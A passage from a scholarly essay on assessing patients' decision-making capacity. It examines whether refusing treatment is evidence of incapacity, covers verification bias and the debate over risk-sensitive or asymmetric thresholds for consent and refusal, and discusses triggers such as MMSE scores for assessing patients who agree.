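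| Incapable patients per 1,000 | Refusal rate, incapable and capable | Likelihood ratio | Incapable among those who refuse | Incapable among those who consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15% and 10% | 1.5 | 45 of 115 (39%) | 255 of 885 (29%) |
| 300 | 60% and 10% | 6 | 180 of 250 (72%) | 120 of 750 (16%) |
| 700 | 60% and 10% | 6 | 420 of 450 (93%) | 280 of 550 (51%) |

With a ratio of 6, a refusal is a good reason to arrange an assessment promptly, but it can't replace one. Even in the bottom row, 30 capable patients have refused, and a doctor who inferred incapacity from refusal would override them all. The last column shows that if 70% of patients lack capacity, a patient who consents is still slightly more likely than not to lack it, even though consent is fairly strong evidence that she has capacity. In both of the lower rows, doctors who assessed only the patients who refused would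 miss 40% of those who lack capacity.

Refusing treatment is also evidence about capacity for that decision only. Among the patients with psychosis, 18 of 80 lacked capacity to decide about treatment but had capacity to decide whether to join a research project that collected blood or saliva samples.

### Why referral figures cannot fill the gap

Hospital records of capacity assessments cannot be used to calculate how good doctors are at suspecting incapacity if doctors only refer patients whose capacity they already doubt. This problem is called verification bias. Every incapable patient in the records is then one whom a doctor suspected, so sensitivity comes out at 100%, however many incapable patients the doctors overlooked.

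The same thing happens with refusal in the first invented hospital. If doctors assess all 115 patients who refuse and none who consent, they will record 45 incapable patients, all of whom refused. Someone who relied on those records would conclude that every incapable patient refuses, when only 15% do.

Verification bias can be severe even when doctors check some patients who test positive and some who test negative. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a study of 487 people who came to a hospital with chest pain and had an ultrasound of the heart under stress. Doctors then performed an angiogram, the definitive X-ray test for coronary artery disease, on 62.5% of the patients whose ultrasound was positive but only 6.9% of those whose ultrasound was negative. Among patients who had an angiogram, the ultrasound appeared to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. The corrected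 estimates were 24% and 94%, which meant that the ultrasound missed most cases of the disease.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983. It takes the rate of disease among the checked patients with each test result and applies it to the unchecked patients with the same result. Suppose that the doctors in the invented hospital assess all 115 patients who refuse and a random fifth of the 885 who consent. That makes 177 consenting patients, of whom about 51 would lack capacity. Without correction, refusal would seem to identify 45 of 96 incapable patients, or 47%. The correction scales the 51 up to the whole consenting group:

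$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{45}{45 + \frac{51}{177}\times 885} = \frac{45}{45+255} = 15\%$$

If the doctors assess no consenting patients, the fraction 51/177 becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Anywhere from 0 to 885 of the patients who consented could be incapable, so the sensitivity of refusal could be anything from 5% to 100%. No statistical method can narrow that range without information or assumptions about the patients who consented.

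Assessing a few consenting patients may not be enough either. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and 40 of the 400 with normal scans also have a biopsy. If the biopsies reveal two cancers, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 77%. If they reveal one, it is 87%, and if they reveal none, it is 100%. They also found a published study of cervical cancer screening that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it happened to contain no missed cases, when a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

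A hospital that assessed a handful of consenting patients and found them all capable could make the same mistake. The random sample of 177 would be much safer, because it would contain dozens of incapable patients. Its estimate would usually fall between about 13% and 19%.

The sample has to be random, or close to it. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, the method of Begg and Greenes assumes that the test result is the only reason for checking a patient. Here, that would mean doctors choose whom to assess only by whether the patient refused. But doctors who assess a consenting patient have usually noticed something else, such as confusion. The consenting patients they assess are then more likely than the rest to lack capacity, so the correction exaggerates how much incapacity doctors have missed.

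The South London records show how large the error could be. Brown and colleagues found that, among voluntary psychiatric patients whose capacity staff had assessed, more than half lacked it. Applying that rate to the 96% with no documented assessment would suggest that more than half of all voluntary patients lacked capacity, whereas the two Maudsley studies put the share at 25% and 39%. To allow for this, the correction would need to include how much more likely staff were to assess an incapable patient than a capable one who had given the same answer, which hardly anyone knows.

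### Disagreement as a reason to doubt someone's judgment

A doctor who relies on a likelihood ratio is reasoning from how often other patients refuse. A doctor can also reason more directly that, because the treatment is plainly right for this patient and she doesn't want it, something must be wrong with her thinking. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* reports interviews with Swedish psychiatrists, some of whom regarded accepting treatment as a sign of capacity and typically assumed that psychiatric patients who rejected it were incapable. They reasoned this way only about psychiatric patients. One of them thought that medical patients who ignored advice understood the consequences.

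For a patient with acute psychosis, that conclusion may often be correct. Whether the disagreement alone is a good reason for it is a separate question. Philosophers have discussed a general version of this question, usually about "peers", two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), defends a principle he calls Independence. When I decide how much weight to give someone's contrary opinion, I must assess her reliability without relying on the reasoning behind my own. In his best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend can't argue that the answer is $43, so the other must have slipped and he can ignore her, because that assumes what is in dispute. He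 could discount her answer if he knew she was drunk or usually gets these sums wrong.

The 75-year-old woman described earlier refuses to have her gangrenous leg amputated. Her surgeon thinks the operation is best for her because she will probably die without it. Under Christensen's principle, he can't use that argument to show that she is a poor judge of whether to have the operation, but he can cite her growing confusion over the past year or her inability to repeat what he has just told her.

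The surgeon can also use statistics about refusal, because they don't depend on his being right about the patient's leg. But he must give the refusal only the weight that the statistics support, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of incapacity. The statistics must also come from assessors who did not treat refusal itself as a sign of incapacity. If the assessors did, as may have happened in the audit at King's, he would be relying on other doctors who had made the same assumption he did.

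In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argues that when two people regard each other as equally good judges, neither can treat a disagreement as even a small sign that the other is the worse judge. Suppose they give their opinions on a long series of questions without ever learning the answers. If one of them could count each disagreement against the other, he would end up confident that he was much the better judge without having checked a single answer, which Elga thinks is absurd. A doctor who took every refusal as a sign of the patient's poor judgment would likewise become ever surer of his own judgment without finding out how any of the patients fared.

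On Elga's view, my confidence that I am right in a disagreement should match how likely I thought I was to be right, in a disagreement of this kind, before I considered the question. This doesn't give everyone's opinion equal weight, because it allows for expertise and for bizarre answers. If the friend in the restaurant gives a share larger than the whole bill, I would have expected in advance that anyone with such an answer was the one who had made the mistake.

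Suppose a woman with a gangrenous foot refuses to have her leg amputated. If she and the surgeon disagree about whether untreated gangrene is likely to kill her, he has good reason to expect that he is right, and her disbelief is some evidence that she doesn't grasp the facts. He has no such reason if they disagree about whether a longer life is worth losing a leg, because the answer depends largely on what she values, and she normally knows that better than he does. The surgeon can't tell from her refusal alone whether she thinks her foot will heal or knows it won't and prefers to die with her body intact, so he has to ask.

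Her authority over her values has limits, because an illness can change what someone cares about, and the physicians who considered the patient with anorexia had to decide whether it had. But the surgeon would need evidence of such a change other than her refusal. A doctor who had known her for 15 years might be able to say whether she had always felt this way about her body or only since she became depressed.

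Thomas Kelly objects that views like Elga's pay too little attention to the reasons on each side. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines two peers with the same evidence, which one has judged correctly and the other has misjudged. If they must give their opinions equal weight, both should move to the midpoint, regardless of who reasoned well. Kelly thinks it matters who reasoned well, because what each should believe still depends on the original evidence together with the fact that they disagree. The one who judged the evidence correctly may be entitled to stay closer to her original view.

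People who have reasoned badly usually think they have reasoned well, so a doctor who is wrong about a patient may be as sure that his reasons are better as a doctor who is right. People also tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones. Kelly could reply that a rule can be correct even if people sometimes misapply it, which is fair as philosophy, but a hospital needs rules that work even when doctors are mistaken. Christensen's principle is safer for deciding whether to doubt a patient because it excludes the doctor's confidence in his own recommendation.

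Kelly's view is more useful once the assessment has begun, because the assessment is meant to find out how the patient reached her decision. One patient in the Maudsley study had severe depression. When Owen and colleagues asked about her low mood, she correctly attributed it to depressive illness, an answer that scored full marks on a measure of insight. But she experienced the illness as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her, and the researchers thought she lacked capacity to decide about medication. They could not have discovered this from her choice alone, or from whether she agreed with the diagnosis.

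Judging the quality of a patient's reasons is different from judging whether her decision is wise. A surgeon might think it foolish for a patient to value an intact body above several more years of life, and still find that she understood the facts and followed her own priorities.

Some patients won't give reasons for refusing. One psychiatrist told Kane and colleagues about a woman who was refusing urgent surgery and would discuss anything except why. The psychiatrist saw her several times to be confident that no mental disorder was impairing her decision, and found that she had capacity, though her family and the staff remained uneasy. Elga and Christensen can explain why this was reasonable. The psychiatrist couldn't judge her reasons but had independent evidence about her mental state, which gave no grounds for overriding her.

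These arguments apply to consent as well as refusal. If the quality of a patient's reasons matters when she refuses, it also matters when she consents. Under the MacCAT-T scoring guidelines, a patient who agrees that a treatment might help her, but on the basis of a delusion, can fail on appreciation just like a patient who rejects it for a delusional reason. A patient's agreement with her doctor is also weak evidence that the doctor is right. Two people who reach the same answer separately have some reason to trust it more, but a patient who agrees just after hearing her doctor's recommendation may only be repeating it.

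## Whether refusing should require more ability than consenting

A refusal can be weak evidence about a patient's abilities and still put far more at stake than agreement would. A man who turns down an operation for appendicitis may die, while a man who accepts it will probably be home within days. Many doctors and philosophers have concluded that patients should need more ability to refuse such a treatment than to accept it. It is easy to confuse three claims here:

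- A refusal justifies checking. Doctors may take most patients' consent at face value but ask for a capacity assessment when someone refuses.
- High stakes justify demanding stronger evidence. The ability a patient needs stays the same, but the assessor should look harder before reaching a verdict.
- High stakes raise the threshold itself. A patient needs more ability to make a dangerous decision than a safe one, however good the evidence about her is.

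An agency that licenses drivers could likewise retest people who have crashed, give lorry drivers a longer test than car drivers, or require lorry drivers to be more skilful, and it could adopt any of these policies without the others. In capacity assessment, only a higher threshold of ability for refusing leads to consent-refusal asymmetry in the strict sense, where a patient can have enough ability to accept a treatment but not enough to refuse it.

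Hardly anyone objects to simply checking a patient's capacity when they refuse treatment. The philosopher den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, defends the practice because the alternative, examining every patient, would be even more paternalistic. But checking can do harm, so *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024) proposes that doctors regard a challenge to someone's capacity as a medical intervention with its own side effects, and avoid it where it is unlikely to change the treatment. A doctor who followed that advice would leave most willing patients unassessed.

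### How the sliding scale developed

The idea of a threshold that rises with risk began largely as a description of practice. In 1977 Loren Roth, Alan Meisel and Charles Lidz described several tests of competency used in the United States, some much easier to pass than others. They noticed that the choice of test depended on the treatment and on the patient's answer. If the treatment offered a good balance of benefit to risk, a patient who consented was given an easy test and a patient who refused was given a hard one. If the balance was poor, the hard test was used for consent and the easy one for refusal.

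Over the next decade, this description became a recommendation. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) recounts that a US presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed a version of it in 1982. The commission thought that when a decision had only minor consequences, patients could need less ability and doctors could check for it less closely, which combines a lower threshold for capacity with weaker evidence that the patient meets it. In 1984 the ethicist James Drane proposed three tiers. A patient who accepted a safe and effective treatment needed little more than awareness of her situation. If the benefits were uncertain, she had to understand her options. If her choice seemed dangerous and irrational to most people, she had to appreciate its consequences and explain the choice in terms of her own beliefs and values.

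*Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) then gave the most influential argument for a risk-sensitive threshold, often called a sliding scale. Both philosophers had worked on the commission's report.

English judges took up the idea in *Re T* (1992). T was 34 weeks pregnant when she was injured in a car accident. She wasn't a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was, and after spending time alone with her mother she refused blood transfusions. When her life was in danger, the courts allowed doctors to give her blood. Lord Donaldson wrote in the Court of Appeal, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The case did not really depend on that principle, since the judges relied heavily on the mother's influence. But in 1997 the same court repeated it in *Re MB*, about a woman whose fear of needles led her to refuse the anaesthetic for a caesarean.

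### Buchanan and Brock's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The abilities behind capacity come in degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no.
2. The threshold should balance the patient's self-determination, which suffers if it is too high, against her well-being, which suffers if it is too low.
3. The harm that may follow from a poor choice ranges from almost nothing to disability or death.
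4. The threshold should therefore vary with the harm and benefit to expect from acting on the patient's choice.
5. Doctors' recommendations usually serve their patients' interests, so a refusal is presumably against the patient's interests, although this presumption may be wrong in a particular case.
6. A patient may therefore have enough ability to consent to a treatment but not enough to refuse it.

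The first four steps don't favour consent over refusal. As Buchanan and Brock say, if a treatment is dangerous and unlikely to help, a patient should need more ability to accept it than to decline it. Refusals usually face the higher standard because of the premise about doctors' recommendations.

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, gives an example. Joe has a cancer that doctors have caught early and can easily reach. The operation to remove it is simple and safe and may save his life. Suppose that an assessor could score Joe's ability from 0 to 100, and that he needs 30 to accept the operation and 70 to refuse it:

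| Joe's score | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lacks capacity, so someone else decides | Lacks capacity, so someone else decides |
| 50 | Has capacity, so he has the operation | Lacks capacity, so someone else decides |
| 80 | Has capacity, so he has the operation | Has capacity, so he does not have the operation |

With a score of 50, Joe can authorise the operation but can't prevent it. Anyone deciding for him in his interests will almost certainly choose the operation, so he will have it whatever he answers. Defenders of the sliding scale can reply that it would be worse to ignore his agreement as well as his refusal. Accepting his agreement at least spares him an unwanted investigation and lets him feel that he has made the choice. But accepting it is then mostly a courtesy, because he would have the operation anyway.

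### Agreement to a wrong recommendation

Doctors' recommendations probably do usually serve patients' interests, but one purpose of asking for consent is to catch those that don't. A doctor may have overlooked an allergy or misread a scan. She may also recommend a treatment that is medically sound but wrong for this patient, such as more chemotherapy for a woman who would rather be comfortable at home. A capable patient can spot such mistakes because she knows her own history and what matters to her. An incapable patient who agrees may not understand enough to notice a mistake, or may be unable to connect what she hears with what she wants.

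Suppose that 5 in 100 recommendations are wrong for the patient, and that 200 incapable patients agree to whatever their doctors recommend. Ten of them will get the wrong treatment. If a low threshold for consent makes all 200 count as capable, their doctors have no reason to ask a relative, who might have noticed the mistake in a few of those ten cases.

A recommended treatment may be wrong, which is a reason to care whether a patient who agrees to it is able to decide. It isn't a reason to trust refusals more, because an incapable patient's refusal doesn't reliably catch mistakes either. Someone who refuses everything, for example, avoids the right treatments along with the wrong ones.

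Buchanan and Brock could answer that a sliding scale already allows for this, since the threshold for accepting a treatment rises with its risk. But the doctor who recommended the treatment is usually the one who estimates its risk. If she underestimates the dangers, she will require too little ability from a patient who agrees to it, when a capable patient's objection would be most useful.

A verdict can depend on such an estimate. A psychiatrist interviewed by Kane and colleagues described a woman with anorexia who had difficulty swallowing. Another assessor had found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. The psychiatrist found that she had capacity after a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought. Other support may have helped her too, but if the new estimate made the difference, the finding about her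 capacity changed because of new information about the risk of those foods.

The European Court of Human Rights has criticised doctors for failing to question a patient's refusal and, in another case, a patient's consent. In *Arskaya v Ukraine* (2013), a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors accepted his refusals without question. In *Traskunova v Russia* (2022), a woman's mental illness had worsened during a clinical trial. Her doctors invited her to join a second trial and accepted her consent, apparently without assessing whether she could make that decision. She later died, and a rule that treated agreement as the safe answer would not have protected her.

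Buchanan and Brock's argument is much stronger in Joe's case than in some others. When an operation is safe and the cancer is curable, asking for his consent is unlikely to reveal a mistake by the doctor. That is less true of a third round of chemotherapy or a move to a nursing home, where a doctor can easily be wrong about what the patient would want.

### Objections to the asymmetry

Mark Wicclair made the best-known objection in 1991. He found it odd to say that accepting a treatment takes much less ability than refusing it, because the patient has to compare what will happen with and without the treatment whichever she chooses. Brock replied the same year that consenting and refusing are different decisions. He argued that they must involve different reasoning, or they would not lead to different choices, so a patient might be competent to make one and not the other.

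Brock is right that consenting and refusing can reveal different things about a patient, and a refusal may expose a problem that consent would have left hidden. If Joe refuses because he thinks the surgeon is an impostor, the assessor learns that he doesn't appreciate his situation. But Joe might hold the same belief while agreeing to the operation for some other reason. Brock's reply doesn't explain why refusing should require more ability.

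Ian Wilks offered a better analogy in 1999. A mediocre acrobat may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. The acrobat is equally skilled in both cases, so the difference in competence comes from the danger. Pugh replies that being good at walking a tightrope includes not getting hurt, whereas people can make their own decisions competently and still harm themselves. This is a good answer if capacity is only the ability to decide for oneself, but someone who thinks the concept also exists to protect patients may not accept that premise.

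Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that anyone competent to consent to a treatment must be competent to refuse it. Yet they think doctors should override some refusals. They describe a severely depressed man who wants to starve himself to death. Drugs have not helped, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) and then intravenous fluids. He has no delusions, understands that his illness is probably reversible, and knows that he will die without treatment. One day he feels slightly less hopeless and agrees to everything, but he refuses again just before a doctor inserts the drip.

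The patient's understanding stays the same as his mood rises and falls. Culver and Gert think that his doctors would treat him without questioning his competence on the day he agreed, and would be right to override him when he refused. They think overriding him is justified because his refusal is seriously irrational, since it would kill him and benefit nobody. They would rather doctors say so openly than stretch the meaning of "incompetent" to cover him.

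den Hartogh replies that this position differs only verbally from a variable threshold. Both allow doctors to override a refusal because of its consequences, and Culver and Gert just consider ability and harm one after the other. He is right that the two approaches could lead to the same treatment for the same patients. The wording still matters, however. If doctors say that a man lacks capacity, the argument will be about his mind, and if they say that his decision is too harmful to respect, they have to defend that judgment.

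G. S. Cale objected in 1999 that judging competence by outcomes brings in values that don't belong there. Cale thought risk might justify a more careful assessment, but not a higher standard. The lawyer Elyn Saks had already asked who should define harm. A surgeon may think death is the worst outcome, while his patient thinks losing a leg is worse. If the surgeon's view sets the threshold, the patient needs more ability only because she disagrees with him about which outcome is worse.

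den Hartogh answers that a fixed threshold also needs a justification. If self-government were all that mattered, he argues, patients would need only enough ability to tell their options apart and choose one. Any stricter requirement already gives weight to something else, usually their welfare. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a fixed threshold is free of values. It doesn't fully answer Saks, though, because a society could weigh those values once, when it sets a threshold for everyone, and not leave each assessor to weigh them again for each patient.

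In 2021 Graber argued that asymmetrical capacity makes no sense, because there is no way to say whether a patient who has capacity to consent but not to refuse has capacity to make the decision. Suppose a nurse asks, before Joe has made up his mind, whether he has capacity to decide about the operation. With his score of 50, neither yes nor no would be correct. But the hospital needs an answer, since it determines whether Joe or someone else makes the decision.

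Doctors can take refusals seriously without raising this puzzle. Daniel Brudney and Mark Siegler argued in 2015 that the justified difference between refusal and consent is in when to check capacity. Higher risk gives a doctor more reason to consider capacity, and refusals often carry more risk. But the risk doesn't determine how much ability the patient needs once the assessment begins.

den Hartogh adds that the verdict must apply to both answers. If Joe refuses and an assessor finds that he lacks capacity, his consent would have been invalid too. Should he change his mind the next morning, the surgeon still needs permission from his legal representative. On this view, the depressed man's consent to ECT on his better day would not be enough if he had lacked capacity when he refused and nothing but his answer had changed. Nor could a hospital drop its doubts about a patient just because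 she had given in, as the doctors at Bellevue sometimes seem to have done.

A threshold can still rise with risk on den Hartogh's account, but the risk depends on all the options, whichever one the patient picks. One of Joe's options is to refuse the operation and die of a curable cancer, so his choice is risky even if he is happy to have the operation. If the choice requires a score of 70 and Joe scores 50, he lacks capacity whether he accepts or refuses. But den Hartogh doesn't ask doctors to check everyone who agrees, so most patients like Joe would sign their own consent forms and nobody would discover that they lacked capacity. In practice the results would be much the same as under Buchanan and Brock's proposal, except for patients who first refuse and then agree.

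### Better evidence at the same threshold

Many critics of the sliding scale accept that risk should affect how carefully doctors assess capacity. Pugh develops this view in reply to Thomas Douglas, who in 2022 distinguished a patient's true capacity from the level of capacity she must show in a test. Douglas suggested making the test harder for refusals, because wrongly accepting a refusal usually does more harm than wrongly accepting a consent. Pugh objects that this ignores what a capable patient loses when doctors override her. Although a harder test identifies more patients who lack capacity, it also wrongly fails more who have it.

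Better evidence can reduce both errors. Pugh adapts a case from the Mental Capacity Act's Code of Practice in which a man, Elliot, has agreed to move into a care home, but breaks his leg and tells hospital staff he won't go back to the home. The nurses think he is confused and depressed. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might find he isn't depressed, which could prevent a false finding of incapacity. His daughter might say that his new wishes contradict everything he has told her, which would be a reason to talk to him further before accepting them.

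Pugh would not investigate every patient this thoroughly, because it takes time and can distress people or undermine their trust in their own judgment. Pugh thinks these drawbacks are justified if Joe refuses the operation. If he agrees to it, a lighter check may be enough, since a mistake about his capacity would do little harm. But the harm would be small only if the operation is right for him, so this view also depends on the premise that doctors' recommendations usually serve patients' interests.

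Wilks objected that checking less carefully is the same as lowering the standard, just as setting an easier exam makes it easier to get a given grade. Pugh answers that an easier exam doesn't change what it means to have learned the material, but only passes more students who haven't. Pugh is right about the concept, but Wilks has a practical point, because if nobody tests the patients who agree, those with too little ability will pass, just as they would under a lower standard.

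According to Shipsides and colleagues, the Mental Capacity Act also sets the same threshold for consent and refusal. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, at first repeated Lord Donaldson's principle. Later in 1993 it doubted that "greater capacity" existed, as distinct from the ability to understand more information, and concluded that patients need only understand the information in broad terms. It still expected courts to demand stronger proof when the consequences were grave. But in 2008 the House of Lords ruled in *Re B*, a child protection case, that civil courts have only one standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

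Risk still matters under the Act, but less directly, because it can add to what a person has to understand. Shipsides and colleagues imagine two men with the same head injuries who want to make a speculative investment, one with a small part of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. The second man has more to understand, including how he would pay for his care if he lost the money, so he may lack capacity for his decision even though the first man has capacity for his. Joe's answer doesn't change what he has to understand, because he has to understand the consequences of both options whichever he chooses.

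Shipsides and colleagues also think that assessors should put more time and effort into high-risk cases, and they interpret the two European judgments this way. In an emergency, though, something like the asymmetry between refusal and consent returns. A doctor outside court needs only a reasonable belief that the patient lacks capacity, and Shipsides and colleagues expect that little evidence will be enough when time is very short and treatment would save the patient's life. The doctor could then override a refusal on evidence that would seem weak if there were more time.

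If they are right about the Act, some research on incapacity used a stricter test than English law does. Owen and colleagues compared the sliding scale they used at the Maudsley to the principle in *Re MB*. Some patients they found incapable might have passed the Act's test.

### Which mistakes each threshold produces

Kim and Berens (2023) give the most recent full defence of a risk-sensitive threshold in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, arguing that it is coherent and avoids paternalism. They picture a scale of ability on which 0 is a coma and 100 is perfect. Most patients are obviously capable or obviously incapable, but some fall in an uncertain zone between the two. A fixed threshold ignores risk, so it sits in the middle of this zone. A variable threshold is lower for low-risk decisions and higher for high-risk ones.

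Some invented numbers show what follows. Take 3,200 patients spread evenly across the uncertain zone, of whom 2,880 face low-risk decisions and 320 face high-risk ones. Suppose that the chance of a patient really being capable rises steadily from 0 at the bottom of the zone to 1 at the top. The fixed threshold is halfway up, and the variable threshold is a quarter of the way up for low-risk decisions and three-quarters of the way up for high-risk ones:

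| | Capable patients judged incapable | Incapable patients judged capable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, low-risk decisions | 360 | 360 |
| Fixed threshold, high-risk decisions | 40 | 40 |
| Variable threshold, low-risk decisions | 90 | 810 |
| Variable threshold, high-risk decisions | 90 | 10 |

The variable threshold produces more errors in total than the fixed threshold, 1,000 compared with 800. But it wrongly denies capacity to fewer capable patients (180 compared with 400), and it lets fewer incapable patients make a high-risk decision (10 compared with 40). This is why Kim and Berens can say that a fixed threshold finds more competent people incompetent. Their conclusion depends on low-risk decisions being much more common than high-risk ones, which is surely true.

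The variable threshold is more paternalistic than the fixed one towards people who face high-risk decisions, even if it is less paternalistic overall. Under the variable threshold, assessors find that 90 capable patients in this group lack capacity, compared with 40 under the fixed one. If refusing life-saving treatment counts as high-risk, many of the 90 will be capable people who refused it.

Passing the 810 incapable patients as capable does little harm if they are choosing between two painkillers. It does more harm if "low-risk" includes everyone who agrees to a major treatment because a doctor recommended it. The group would then contain people like the Japanese cancer patients whose doctors had not noticed their incapacity. If risk belongs to the whole choice, as Den Hartogh holds, many of them would move into the high-risk group.

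Counting errors this way also assumes that whether someone is capable is a fact that doesn't depend on risk. If so, risk changes only the threshold used in the test, as Douglas suggested. Buchanan and Brock, however, hold that risk helps determine how much ability a person needs to count as capable.

In practice, assessors do respond to risk. Kim and colleagues concluded from a 2006 experiment with 99 clinicians that experienced clinicians "are clearly influenced by the risk/benefit profile" of the patient's situation (quoted in Fogal and Schwan). Several of the psychiatrists Kane and colleagues interviewed also spoke of "setting the bar" higher when more was at stake. However, the experiment compared a drug trial with a trial of brain surgery, not consent with refusal of the same proposal, so it is not direct evidence that clinicians are stricter about refusals.

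In a 2022 systematic review, Berens and Kim found 41 publications that argued for or against risk-sensitive assessment. Of these, 22 supported a risk-sensitive threshold, 12 supported varying only the required evidence with risk, and 7 endorsed neither. These figures count publications, so someone who wrote three articles counts three times. Not everyone who supports a risk-sensitive threshold supports asymmetry between consent and refusal. Den Hartogh, who is among the 22, does not.

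The review suggests that much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what capacity is. None of the nine publications that treated capacity purely as a matter of the patient's abilities supported a risk-sensitive threshold, while 16 of the 17 that also counted outside circumstances did. People in the two groups may agree about when to override a patient but disagree about whether to say she lacks capacity.

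Newer work has not settled the matter. Pugh's article, published in a 2025 journal volume, rejects a variable threshold. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, also from 2025, endorses one and gives the variable threshold as the reason Appelbaum's group never set a pass mark for the four abilities.

### Replacing or widening the concept

Fogal and Schwan think the dispute is a reason to give up the concept of capacity. They imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, each with an infected toe that the doctors want to amputate. Both have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, dislike the idea of losing a toe, and doubt that the operation is necessary, partly because of their paranoia. Their abilities are identical. If the infection returns, Gretel's doctors can treat it, but Hansel has other illnesses and would almost certainly die.

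Fogal and Schwan think doctors should accept Gretel's refusal but not Hansel's. A fixed threshold can't give that result, because both patients would pass or both would fail. A risk-sensitive threshold can, but only if doctors judge that Hansel lacks capacity, even though he is deciding just as autonomously as Gretel. In their view, this hides the real reason for overriding him, which is that protecting his life matters more than respecting a somewhat impaired decision.

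Fogal and Schwan would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure of how autonomous a decision is, unaffected by the stakes. Doctors would then openly weigh that measure against the patient's welfare, her values, the harm of treating her against her will, and fairness. Above some level that most adults could reach, her decision would stand regardless of the other considerations. They describe what such a measure should be like but leave building it for later.

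Their proposal describes cases like Hansel's more accurately, and it wouldn't require anyone to claim that a patient's abilities depend on her answer. But it would ask doctors to make more open-ended judgments about other people's lives, whereas even a crude threshold can protect patients from a doctor who is sure she knows best. Den Hartogh, who would also stop using capacity as a yes-or-no concept, concedes that people often misjudge other people's interests, and he considers this the strongest argument for basing the law only on the patient's abilities.

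Mark Navin, Abram Brummett and Jason Wasserman proposed a different change in 2022, which would let some patients who fail the standard test still refuse treatment. Under the standard account, a patient is expected to compare her options. They argue that grasping a treatment's burdens, or having goals that conflict with it, may give her enough authority to refuse. For example, a woman with dementia might be unable to compare dialysis with the alternatives but still know that she can't bear hours attached to a machine.

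Their argument doesn't depend on how risky the refusal is, and they leave open whether anything similar applies to consent. If it doesn't, some patients could refuse a treatment without being able to consent to it, the reverse of Buchanan and Brock's asymmetry. Fogal and Schwan sympathise with the concern but consider the proposal too conservative, because each of the new kinds of capacity is still judged yes or no on the same four abilities.

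## Ways to check agreement as well as refusal

Any threshold of ability a hospital adopts protects only the patients whom somebody assesses, and doctors seldom assess those who agree. Hospitals could change that by using triggers for assessment unrelated to the patient's answer, by improving tests and training, or by testing everybody. The law can also require an independent check on people who comply. There is little evidence about how well any of these remedies works in ordinary practice. England and Wales went furthest, with a legal rule that applied whether or not people objected, but the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2026.

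### Triggers that ignore the answer

The simplest trigger is a low score on a cognitive test that every patient takes on admission. The best-known test, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), has 30 points and covers such things as orientation, memory and attention. The 2011 review *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* pooled likelihood ratios for three ranges of score. The last column applies them to wards where 26% of patients lack capacity, the review's own estimate:

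| MMSE score | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the patient lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 20 to 24 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Above 24 | 0.14 | 5% |

A score below 20 is a good reason to assess someone, but a score in the middle range is of almost no use to a doctor. A high score is reassuring but not conclusive, since the woman in Lausanne with delusions about her breast tumour scored 29.

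In Lausanne, Fassassi and colleagues gave the MMSE to all 157 patients who were not obviously incapable, whatever they had said about their treatment. Twenty-four scored below the usual cut-off, and the psychiatrist found that eight of them lacked capacity. Used as a trigger for assessment, the MMSE would have picked out eight of the 14 incapable patients, the same number the chief residents recognised, along with 16 capable ones. Those errors are tolerable if a low score leads only to an assessment, but very unjust if staff treat the score as proof of incapacity.

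The staff's own doubts may be a better trigger for an assessment, provided somebody asks about them. The resident, the nurse and the chief resident disagreed about 22 of the 157 patients, and the psychiatrist found 11 of those 22 incapable. So if the hospital had assessed every patient whom at least one of the three doubted, it would have found at least 11 of the 14 incapable patients. Given how many patients each of them doubted, this would have taken no more than 27 assessments. Fassassi and colleagues similarly suggest a psychiatric consultation whenever the team disagrees.

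Fourteen patients is a small sample on which to base a policy, and the trigger may depend more on the patient's answer than it appears to. Some staff may have doubted a patient because she had refused something, and Fassassi and colleagues do not report which patients refused. It also mattered that a research fellow asked about every patient, because a nurse might otherwise never have mentioned doubts about a cooperative one.

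Delirium is another obvious trigger for an assessment, but it comes and goes. A single check on admission will miss a patient who becomes confused on her third night, so staff would have to repeat it, preferably just before an important decision. They would also have to act on the result. On the Oxford wards that Soundararajan and Hindmarsh audited, nearly all the older patients had signs of cognitive impairment or delirium, yet most had no documented assessment. A trigger that applies to almost every patient also doesn't help staff choose whom to assess.

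Age alone is a poor reason to assess someone's capacity. Healthy older people rarely lack capacity, so a rule based on age would lead to assessments of many capable people and still miss a young man with psychosis. The Mental Capacity Act does not forbid doctors to take more care with older patients, but a rule that everyone over 70 be assessed would encourage the assumptions based on age that the Act is meant to prevent.

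Basing checks on the type of decision is more promising. *Decision-making capacity in adults* (2001), a practical guide for psychiatrists, gives two examples from the Mental Health Act 1983 as it then stood. To continue a detained patient's medication beyond three months, or to give electroconvulsive therapy, doctors needed either the patient's consent or a second doctor's opinion. For psychosurgery and implants of sex hormones, they needed both consent and a second doctor's agreement. Consent counted only if the patient had the capacity to give it, so doctors had to check capacity even when the patient agreed.

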